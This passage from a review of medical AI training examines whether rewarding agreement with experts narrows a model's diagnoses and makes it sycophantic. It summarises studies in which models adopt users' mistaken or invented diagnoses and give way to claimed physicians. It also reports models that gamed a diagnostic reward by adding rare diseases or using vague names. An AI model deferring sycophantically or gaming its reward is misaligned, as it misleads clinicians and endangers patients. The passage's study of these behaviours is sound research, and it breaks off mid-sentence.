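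Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where the answers came from. For each case they chose the best of the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the original physician's plan. They chose SFT in 51.2% of cases, GRPO in 26.2% and the original plan in 22.7%. The reward had trained the GRPO model to reproduce the original physicians' decisions, which the reviewers chose least often.

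The reviewers read explanations as well as plans, which probably explains much of the difference. They rated SFT slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and treatment feasibility (4.21 against 4.09), but found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. They also found invented or irrelevant material less often in GRPO's answers (15.0% against 18.6%). Liu and colleagues suggest that the GRPO model's reasoning drifted because the reward covered only the final decisions, while SFT had taught the model to imitate a clinical explanation. The preference for SFT is evidence of what persuades clinicians, but finding out which model's plans were better would require data on pregnancies and complications.

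The results for individual treatments are more mixed than we would expect from a simple drift toward common answers. In standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF), laboratory staff mix eggs and sperm in a dish, while in intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI) they inject a single sperm into each egg. Recall measures how often the model chose a treatment for the patients who received it.

| Recorded treatment | Share of records | Recall, SFT | Recall, GRPO |
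|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IVF | 59.6% | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| Standard ICSI | 11.6% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Short-protocol IVF | 8.2% | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| Genetic testing for a single-gene disease | 2% | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| IVF combined with ICSI | 1.8% | 6.3% | 0% |

A matching reward would produce the changes for standard IVF and standard ICSI if the model could not tell some of these patients apart. Suppose 55% of patients with a certain kind of record had IVF and 45% had ICSI. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions matches the actual treatment 50.5% of the time, while a model that always answers IVF matches it 55% of the time. The reward therefore favours never answering ICSI for these patients. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to narrow a model's answers in this way, even when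 several answers are valid.

But recall also rose for some rare treatments, probably partly because Liu and colleagues had deliberately filled the GRPO training set with rare cases and cases that the SFT model confused. They had also added cases of IVF combined with ICSI, but that did not help with this treatment. The test set had only roughly 820 patients, so the improvement in single-gene testing amounts to about three patients and the decline in standard ICSI to about nine.

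The regimen results suggest that every version relied heavily on the most common choice. Macro F1, which weights rare and common regimens equally, was 7.8% for SFT and 6.9% for GRPO. A program that chose the same one of the 12 regimens for every patient, and was right 62% of the time, would score about 6.4%. Liu and colleagues point out that several regimens may suit the same patient, so the reward can penalise a reasonable alternative because the physician chose something else.

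### When doctors disagree with one another

An agreement reward needs a reference answer even when the experts disagree. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 914 descriptions of medical problems for *AcuityBench* and asked how urgently each person needed care. The four possible answers range from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Labels for 247 cases came from earlier datasets, and 20 emergency physicians rated the rest, with five ratings per case.

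The physicians' ratings were close enough for a consensus on 450 of these cases and far apart on 217. Their agreement was 0.86 on the consensus cases and 0.04 on the ambiguous ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer could still use the middle rating of an ambiguous case as its label, but another panel might well produce a different one.

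Linzmayer and colleagues ran a small test of this on 20 of the most disputed cases. An emergency physician from outside the panel agreed with the panel's middle rating in six cases and with GPT-5.4's answer in ten, but thought GPT-5.4 had identified the source of the uncertainty well in all 20. One patient had pupils of unequal size after a head injury. The physician and the model both identified the key question as whether the difference was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home. A reward for matching the label would mark one of these answers wrong and give it no credit for identifying the right question.

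Models also gave much more uniform answers than the physicians did. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, a majority of those answers gave the same level of urgency, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. The models leaned towards more urgent care, by about a third of a level on average. The comparison cannot show whether agreement training caused the uniformity, because these were finished commercial models. Still, a user who asks all three for a second opinion may see a consensus that doctors do not share.

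Unusual cases would seem to be where agreement with experts does the most harm, but a model can also learn unusual medicine from experts who practised it. Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, turned 5,535 published reports of uncommon cases into 21,874 questions about what happened next, such as which test the doctors ordered or which diagnosis they suspected. They trained three models with GRPO, using a language-model judge that compared each answer with the report. The judge scored four criteria from 0 to 2:

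$$R = \frac{3s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}$$

"Correct" here means matching what the report says happened.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% |

The largest model beat both versions of GPT-5.6, which scored about 60% in the test. That lead may depend on the judge, because the training reward and the test used judges from the same model family. When GPT-5.6 acted as judge, the trained model's score fell by nine points, but Ben Shoham and colleagues did not rescore the other models. The trained models still improved on the untrained ones consistently enough to suggest that rewarding agreement with good records of rare cases teaches models something useful about those cases.

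The trained model's mistakes show the limits of using one doctor's next step as the correct answer. For a patient with a rare bone and soft-tissue disorder and a painless lump beside the knee, the model recommended magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The judge marked this wrong because the doctors had ordered an X-ray and an ultrasound first and the MRI later. In training, an answer that scores 0 for "correct" loses six of the 14 points, even if it is sensible.

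Ben Shoham and colleagues had a language model sort all of the largest model's failures by cause. On questions about what to do next, about three quarters of the failures were disagreements over which of several defensible steps to take first, and none was a clinical error. Across all question types, clinical errors made up 2% of the decisions. The true share of clinical errors is probably higher, because the sorting model had instructions not to label a failure a clinical error when in doubt, and no clinician checked its work. Even so, much of what the reward penalised seems to have been differences in the order of steps.

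### Errors that the labels share

Asking more experts corrects independent errors but not shared ones. If 15 doctors each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading sign, the majority makes the same mistake as each of them. Patient outcomes can reveal a shared error, as they did for the heart attack patients whom physicians had predictably failed to test.

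Knee arthritis is another example. Radiologists grade it on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade, which suggested that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from a study of about 4,200 American patients, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of radiologists' grades. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's score accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained visible features related to the pain that the standard grade did not include.

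A network rewarded for matching the radiologists would have learned to miss it too. Adding more radiologists would not have helped, because they all applied the same scale. Training on outcome labels worked partly because the data included patients for whom the scale worked poorly. Networks trained without Black patients explained less of the difference.

The conventional grade still has some value. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* found that it was strongly associated with pain in five racial and ethnic populations, even in knees with mild disease. Pain also depends on mood, expectations and past experience, so it is an imperfect label for joint damage. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. It was better on average, and especially for a group that the grade had served poorly, but nobody has shown that patients who received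 surgery based on its predictions would do better.

When a model produces the labels, training on them can pass on its mistakes. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, using MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of questions about calculating medical risk scores from patients' notes. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts and scripts calculated the scores. Some facts were wrong, some scripts didn't follow the scoring rules, and some questions were unanswerable because the notes lacked the necessary information.

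Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the scores, with web search and a program for arithmetic, and generally kept a new label if at least four copies agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores, nearly always without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels 74% of the time and the original labels 20% of the time.

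Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, changing only the labels used for the reward. Both copies started at 28% on the 50 questions with physicians' answers. The copy trained on the old labels reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new ones reached 51.9%. The difference was 8.7 points on a larger test set graded with the new labels, and about one point on related medical tests. The 50 questions exaggerate the usual effect because they were chosen for the disagreement between the old and new labels. Also, only one physician answered each question. But the results clearly show that a model learns the mistakes in its labels along with the correct answers.

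The correction in this experiment brought the labels closer to physicians' judgement, so the experiment supports using expert labels over unchecked model labels. Unlike most diagnoses, though, a risk score follows published rules, so a careful physician can work out the right answer without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

Faulty labels also cause correct answers to be marked wrong during testing. When Ye and colleagues graded leading models with the old labels, the models' accuracy was 16 to 23 points lower than with the corrected labels. A developer who saw only the old scores would have concluded that the models were worse at arithmetic or reading than they were, and might have trained them to give wrong answers.

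### Why raters prefer typical answers

Ratings can favour conventional answers even if nobody tells the raters which answers are conventional, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in a public set of human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under a language model that had only been pretrained. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable answers.

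To work out what this does to a trained model, Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer $y$ as its true merit plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias. Training usually also includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best trained model is then

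$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

$\gamma$ is 1 without the bias and 2 when $\alpha = \beta$. In the second case, if the original model gives two equally good answers 70% and 30% of the time, the trained model gives them 84% and 16% of the time.

The bias also means that a rare diagnosis needs a larger advantage in true merit to compete with a common one. Suppose the original model gives a common diagnosis 95% of the time and a rare one 5% of the time, and the rare one is right. For the trained model to give the two equally often, the rare diagnosis needs an advantage of $2.9\beta$ without the bias and $5.9\beta$ with $\gamma = 2$. In general, the bias multiplies the required advantage by $\gamma$.

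Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the ratings at 0.57 when one language model measured typicality and 0.65 when another did. These estimates use the average probability per word or part of a word, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for whole answers. The ratings also did not come from clinicians, and typical wording is different from a typical diagnosis. A doctor may well prefer a surprising answer that explains every symptom. Still, a rare diagnosis usually makes the text less predictable, so the bias could affect medical ratings too.

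Replacing the human raters with a language model would not obviously help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language-model judges favoured text that was easy for them to predict, regardless of who wrote it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that most raters share. It also found that SFT can leave answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and has no built-in tendency towards uniformity.

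A model that always gives the typical answer may still be able to produce others. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses with a probability for each, instead of just one response, variety in creative writing rose to about two thirds of the model's level after pretraining alone. It is unclear whether the same request would also recover a neglected diagnosis.

### The case for the conventional answer

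Most patients with common symptoms have common diseases, and a model that disagrees with doctors is often wrong. On the 527 AcuityBench cases with one clear answer, the 12 models tested chose the right level of urgency between 53% and 85% of the time. When they replied in ordinary conversation instead of picking a level, they understated the urgency in 14% to 36% of cases. Newer models may do better, but these models' answers should not override the physicians' consensus. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also notes that making a model's text less probable tends to add more incoherence than originality.

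How far to trust a model's disagreements with experts depends on its accuracy. Suppose experts are right in 90% of cases with two possible answers, a model is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the experts are right in 18 of those. If the model improves to 95%, it is right in 68% of the disagreements. Disagreeing would then earn more reward on average than agreeing at an agreement weight of 0.2, but not at 0.4. The same weight therefore does little harm to a weak model but more to a strong one.

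These figures justify following the experts most of the time, but not, by themselves, rewarding agreement. If training uses outcome labels, a model that is usually wrong when it disagrees with the experts already loses reward for those disagreements. The agreement term helps when there are too few outcomes to learn from.

Suppose experts are right about 70% of patients of a certain kind, and the training data include only five such patients. There is a 16% chance that the experts were wrong about at least three of the five, in which case a reward for correctness alone trains the model to disagree with them. With an agreement term weighted at 0.2, this would take at least four mistakes, which has a 3% chance. But if the experts are wrong about 70% of such patients, the model should learn to disagree, and the agreement term lowers the chance that it does from 84% to 53%. With 100 patients,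 a correctness reward would almost never teach the wrong lesson in either situation, and the agreement term could only hinder learning.

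## Does rewarding expert agreement make a model sycophantic?

Rewarding agreement with experts trains a model to conform, which means giving the answer that experts outside the conversation would give. It may also train the model to defer, which means giving way to the person in the conversation, depending on details of the training data that developers rarely report. Deference becomes sycophancy when the model adopts a view because the user holds it.

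### Where conformity and deference differ

If most doctors would diagnose indigestion from the notes on the woman with nausea and an aching jaw, a purely conforming model and a purely deferential one would answer as follows.

| User suggests | True diagnosis | Conforming model | Deferential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigestion | Indigestion | Indigestion | Indigestion |
| Indigestion | Heart attack | Indigestion | Indigestion |
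| Heart attack | Indigestion | Indigestion | Heart attack |
| Heart attack | Heart attack | Indigestion | Heart attack |

A model that follows expert consensus and one that defers to the user give different answers only when the user disagrees with most doctors. In those cases, following the consensus prevents an error if the user is wrong and causes one if the user is right. Clinicians usually suggest the conventional answer, so when that answer is wrong, both models make the same mistake, and a test cannot show whether conformity or deference caused it.

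### How an agreement reward could teach deference

Suppose the training prompts are hospital notes that end with a doctor's suspected diagnosis, and the label is the diagnosis that the same doctor finally recorded. If the suspected diagnosis matches the label in 95% of cases, and the diagnosis the model infers from the findings matches it in 70%, then the model gets an average reward of 0.95 for copying the note and 0.70 for reasoning. After such training, the model may also copy a diagnosis that its user suggests. A prompt can also hint at the doctors' opinion without stating a diagnosis. CLR-voyance, for example, is rewarded largely for matching what a hospital team did next, and its input lists the drugs already given, which can reveal what the team suspected.

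Outcome labels weaken the incentive to copy the doctor but don't remove it. If the doctor's suspicion is right in 80% of cases and the model's own prediction is right in 70%, copying the doctor still earns more reward. But copying earns nothing when the doctor was wrong, whereas an expert label rewards the model for copying an error that the doctor never corrected.

Raters can teach deference more directly. If a clinician states a view in the conversation and then scores the answers, agreeing with that view may earn a bonus of $\alpha$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, as in the earlier analysis of typical answers, the best trained model's odds of agreeing are

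$$\text{new odds} = \text{original odds} \times e^{\alpha/\beta}$$

If the original model accepted a wrong suggestion 10% of the time, the trained one would accept it 23% of the time when $\alpha = \beta$ and 45% when $\alpha = 2\beta$. A reward model such as ClinRM, which receives the correct answer along with the response, is less likely to give this bonus.

A model may also learn that statements from authorities tend to match the label, and some deference to them is sensible. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the model is 80% sure of one, and a user insists on the other. If physicians are right 90% of the time on such questions, a physician's objection should lower the model's confidence to 31%, and it should switch. An objection from a layperson who is right 55% of the time should lower it only to 77%. But the model cannot verify that a user is a physician. If half of the people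 who claim to be physicians are laypeople, an objection from someone making that claim should lower its confidence to 60%, and it should keep its answer.

An agreement reward need not have any of these effects. If the prompts contain no opinions, training a model to match a panel's answers gives it no practice in following someone's opinion. If the prompts contain users' mistaken suggestions and an independent panel supplies the labels, the reward penalises deference, because a model that follows a wrong suggestion disagrees with the panel.

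### Patients who are wrong

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models in the role of an emergency doctor. Another model played a patient who wanted care that guidelines advise against: opioids for recent back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine. The doctor's instructions included the guideline and told it to show empathy. The patient pressed the request over ten exchanges using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour or citing a supposed journal article.

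Each model had 75 conversations, and a panel of three other models judged whether it had agreed to the request. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel (kappas of 0.94 and 0.96). Models agreed in about 36% of conversations on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never agreed and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. The rate varied little by tactic, from 35% to 39%. It varied more by request, with models agreeing to 44% of requests for scans, 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 52% of conversations.

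Refusing was the conventional answer in all three scenarios, so a model that simply followed the guideline would have passed. Peng and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their alignment training, but they did not compare training methods. They accessed the models in October 2025, and newer versions have since replaced many of them.

Doctors also give in to such requests, and Peng and colleagues cite this pressure as a cause of unnecessary care. Rewarding a model for matching doctors' recorded decisions would therefore reward it for prescribing the antibiotic whenever the doctor gave in, and the model would learn to give in too. A reward based on the guideline would not have this problem.

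How models rank depends on the test. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models with escalating objections to their answers on diagnostic and biomedical questions, and Google's Gemini models resisted best. But in SycoEval-EM, the three Gemini models gave in 36% to 88% of the time.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) varied how implausible the patient's mistaken belief was. Nine models read 1,391 cases written in the first person and ranked five possible diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then pressed a belief for three turns without reporting new symptoms. The mistaken belief was a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

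On average, models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations when that belief was a plausible alternative, and in 23.2% across all beliefs that named a disease, real or invented. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Changed its diagnosis, plausible alternative | Adopted the plausible alternative | Adopted the invented disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 10.7% | 0% |
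| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | – | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | – | 50.0% |

Gemma adopted an invented disease as its diagnosis half the time. Conformity to expert opinion cannot explain this, because no expert would diagnose an invented disease. Four of the seven open-weight models adopted the invented disease more often than a real but unrelated one.

Many of the changes were not towards the patient's belief. When a patient voiced mild doubt without naming a disease, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. High confidence only partly prevented such changes. After a neutral question, MedGemma abandoned diagnoses it had given the top confidence rating in 1.9% of conversations. After mild doubt, it did so in 26.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 93.5%. Counting every changed answer as sycophancy therefore mixes adopting the user's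 view with instability. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sycophancy score that corrects for this.

Models also adopted plausible errors more often than less plausible ones in MISP-Bench, a benchmark by Jeong, Kim and colleagues with 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of their preprint, reports that models adopted a user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. The benchmark also separates the effects of a user's wrong answer and faulty reasoning. In seven of the ten main models, the two together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Four of the ten did worse when told to verify the reasoning first.

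### Clinicians who are wrong

These tests don't show whether models yield more to a doctor than to a patient. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested this by attributing the same false claim to a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. They put 500 consumer health questions to five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials. In half of the trials, the false claim came with the question. In the other half, the user raised it as an objection after the model had answered, and the analysis kept only conversations in which that answer was correct. The table shows how often models then gave way.

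| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.4% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 20.8% |
| All five | 5.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of a model yielding were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. But two models yielded more to students than to physicians, and Mistral yielded less to nurses than to laypeople. A learned rule that more authority means more reward would not predict these exceptions.

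Sensible respect for expertise cannot explain most of these errors either. In half of the trials, the model's instructions contained the verified answer, which should have outweighed a stranger's word. Models still gave in to 6.3% of objections in those trials, compared with 7.8% in trials without the verified answer.

Fabricated evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared. When the false claim came with the question, citing several invented sources raised how often models gave way from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the claim came in a later objection, citing them lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models and found that more of it went into checking the user's evidence when the user objected later. When more than 40% of the reasoning went into re-examining the model's own earlier answer, the model gave way about 77% of the time.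 This is only a correlation, and written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The rates are much lower than those in the patient studies, but the tests are too different to compare. Ping and colleagues used factual questions and a single objection, while Peng and colleagues used ten rounds of pressure. The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. Questions about risk factors and how common a disease is had a rate of 16.6%, and no other category exceeded 5.5%.

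A user can also quote an expert. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five commercial models 200 dental cases. They presented each case without a hint, with a hint that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and with the same wrong diagnosis attributed to a radiologist. Accuracy was between 53.5% and 65.0% without a hint, and fell to between 28.5% and 44.0% with the radiologist's supposed opinion. The odds of sycophancy were 2.92 times as high with the radiologist as with the unattributed hint. The models' stated confidence was no lower when they were wrong. Geduk and colleagues asked each model each question only once and always in the same order, but they used a new session each time, so earlier answers could not have influenced later ones.

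Impersonal authorities, such as guidelines and discharge notes, have a similar effect. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes a benchmark that presents false claims as neutral statements, as a patient's belief, or as text from an authority. Claims attributed to an authority misled the models 69.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for all claims. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses 8,627 questions from the same benchmark and pairs each fabricated clinical claim with a hint that attributes the same wrong answer to the same supposed source but gives no clinical content. This design separates the effect of false evidence from that of naming an answer.

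Claimed expertise therefore usually increases deference, though not in every model. Training may have taught models that experts' answers match the label, but pretraining could also teach them to defer to experts, since specialists are more often right in the text that models learn from. Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations.

### What changes deference in training

The idea that rewards teach deference comes from work on general chatbots. Manoranjan and colleagues summarise studies from 2023 onwards by Perez, Wei, Sharma and others, which found that models' tendency to repeat users' views grew with model size and instruction tuning. The studies also found that preference models, which developers train to predict the answers people will prefer, rewarded this tendency. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) argues that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful.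 OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model endorse implausible claims.

This history supports the worry that a model will become sycophantic when clinicians rate answers to their own questions. It is weaker evidence of a problem when a panel labels cases in advance, because those experts express no view in the conversation for the model to agree with.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, show that a model can become more deferential even when nobody rewards it for agreeing. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

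Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. About a third of that gap came from the user's belief and the rest from a general loss of accuracy. When the user expressed sadness without stating a belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

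Fine-tuning itself did not cause the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

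The experiment used supervised fine-tuning without a reward, so it is only indirectly relevant to agreement rewards, but it shows that training for one quality can change deference as a side effect. Whether deference rises or falls could depend on whose style the model learns. Guideline panels write in a direct style that may be closer to the cold training text, whereas having clinicians score answers for bedside manner might have the same effect as the warm text.

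Some medical training seems to reduce deference. MedGemma, which has the same base model as Gemma but further medical training, changed its diagnosis much less often than Gemma when patients suggested a plausible alternative (48.3% against 79.2%). It also lost less accuracy on exam cases (17.1 points against 31.9). We cannot tell from a single pair of models which part of the medical training helped, but the comparison is evidence against the view that medical training makes a model more deferential.

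Developers can also train models directly against deference. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models to reject requests for false medical information that a model should have recognised as illogical. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that the models then rejected 99% to 100% of these requests. The models still accepted reasonable requests and performed well on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge.

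These studies show that models give way to mistaken users, that most do so more often when the user claims to be a physician, and that training can raise or lower the rate. None of them compared how often otherwise identical models gave way when trained with and without a reward for agreeing with experts. It is plausible that such a reward causes sycophancy, but these studies did not test this.

### An experiment that would test the link

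A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same cases with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Every copy would receive a correctness reward based on outcome labels, because using expert labels would itself reward agreement. Half of the copies would also receive an agreement reward, weighted low enough that disagreeing with experts could still sometimes earn a higher total reward. The other half would receive an equally large bonus for something irrelevant, such as the layout of the answer, as a control like the cold style in the warmth experiment.

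The training prompts would also vary. One version would contain no opinions, another would include the opinion of the clinician who supplied the label, and a third would include a suggestion from someone else that is often wrong. Two rewards and three kinds of prompt make six conditions, and each needs several training runs because results can vary between runs.

After training, simulated users would challenge the models on new cases, making each claim as a patient, as a physician or without identifying themselves. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a similar design for general questions, in which users state an opinion either alone or with a claimed level of expertise. The claims would include conventional errors, unconventional errors and invented diseases, with neutral questions and simple expressions of doubt as controls. The possible effects of the agreement reward would then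 produce different patterns of responses.

| Effect of the reward | Answer before the user speaks | Unconventional or invented claims | Physician compared with patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity only | Closer to the experts | Adopted no more often | Same effect |
| Deference to any user | Little change | Adopted more often | Same effect |
| Deference to authority | Little change | Adopted more often | Larger effect for the physician |

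The experiment would have to be large. Models in Ping and colleagues' study gave way to physicians 9% of the time. Detecting a rise from 9% to 12% with 80% power would take about 1,600 independent conversations in each of the two groups compared. Every condition should use the same questions, because models give way much more easily on some questions than on others.

A test for sycophancy should include some users who are right, because a model that never changes its answer would pass a test made up only of false claims. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Suppose one model accepts 60% of right suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, while another accepts 15% of right suggestions and 5% of wrong ones. The second model defers less, but it is much less useful to a doctor who has noticed a mistake.

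The comparison between prompts matters most to developers. If the agreement reward raised deference only when the prompts contained the labelling clinician's opinion, developers could remove that opinion from the training data and keep the reward. If deference rose even without those opinions, the reward itself would be the cause.

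## Reward designs and tests that leave room for dissent

Developers can use experts' knowledge in a reward without making the experts' answer the highest-scoring one. Several published reward designs do part of this. The evidence for them comes mostly from exam questions and simulated patients, not from patients whose doctors had been wrong.

### Outcome labels where they exist

The most direct remedy is to score answers against what a definitive test showed. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, came close to this with 959 pathology cases, using the confirmed diagnosis as the label. A pathologist usually makes that diagnosis, but with more evidence than the model has at first. The model reads the history and microscope findings, lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. If the correct diagnosis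 is in position $i$ of a list of $n$, it earns

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

With three diagnoses and $\tau = 0.8$, a correct diagnosis earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. If it is the only one listed, it earns 1, no matter how few doctors would have suggested it.

Because the shares add up to 1, this term favours listing only the most likely diagnosis. A model that gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% receives an average reward of 0.50 for naming the first and 0.44 for naming all three. A further bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that could separate the candidates can give the longer list the higher reward. The trained model still listed more than seven diagnoses on average. Its final diagnosis was right in 38.2% of cases, compared with 31.4% for a model trained with a reward of 1 for any list that included the right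 answer.

Rewarding unusual answers can lead to another form of reward hacking. Hua and colleagues found that models added rare diseases to every list or gave names so vague that they matched many diseases, so the researchers added a penalty for both. Only 287 of the training cases had real test results. A simulator supplied the missing results using known associations between diseases and tests, so the simulated patients are probably more typical than real ones.

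### Paying for agreement only when the answer is correct

A developer who wants to keep an agreement reward can make it depend on the outcome. Let $c$ be 1 if the outcome shows the answer was right, $a$ be 1 if the answer matches the expert's, and $b$ be the size of the agreement bonus. The usual reward is $c + ba$, and the outcome-gated version is

$$R = c\,(1 + ba)$$

With the gate, a wrong answer gets no reward, even if every expert endorsed it. In the earlier example, two of eight wrong answers matched a mistaken panel and got an advantage of +1.73. The gate gives all eight a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the case, which is better than learning the panel's mistake.

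The gate weakens the incentive to give the conventional answer but doesn't remove it, because a correct answer still receives more reward when experts share it than when they reject it. With two possible answers, disagreeing with the expert has the higher expected reward when the probability that the expert is wrong exceeds $(1+b)/(2+b)$. Without the gate, the threshold is $(1+b)/2$.

| Agreement bonus | Threshold without the gate | Threshold with the gate |
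|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | never | 66.7% |

To remove the pull entirely, the bonus has to reward something that a correct dissenter can also earn, such as citing the decisive finding.

Liu and colleagues' non-clinical work on answer length provides the best experimental support for gating. When the length reward depended on a correct answer, changes in the weights affected the model's behaviour more predictably.

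A gated reward works only as well as the label it relies on. In Tziakouri and Menolascina's gated reward, that label came from an expert panel, so answers that disagreed with the panel still received no reward.

The size of the gated term also matters. *StructReward* (2026) describes a reward for models that reason about images, in which matching the steps of a reference solution counts only if the final answer is right. With its published weights, a correct, well-formatted answer that matches every step earns up to 1.21. A model that reached the same answer by an unexpected route, matching none of the steps, would get 0.35, less than a third of the maximum. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.10. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reduces this problem in medical image questions by also giving credit to steps that depart from the reference reasoning but still support the correct answer.

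*MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewards a correct answer only if the reasoning is faithful to retrieved evidence. This discourages the model from guessing and then adding superficial citations. The model can still be rewarded when it disagrees with a particular doctor, but not for a correct answer that the retrieved guidelines and papers don't yet support.

### Scoring against the whole panel

When expert judgement is the only available label, a reward can at least preserve the experts' disagreements. Suppose ten doctors assess the patient with sudden, tearing chest pain. Five diagnose a heart attack, four an aortic dissection and one a pulmonary embolism. The model assigns a probability to each diagnosis.

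Scoring by the commonest answer gives the model credit only for the probability it puts on heart attack. A proper scoring rule can instead compare the report with each doctor's vote and average the results. For the Brier score with several options, the average penalty is

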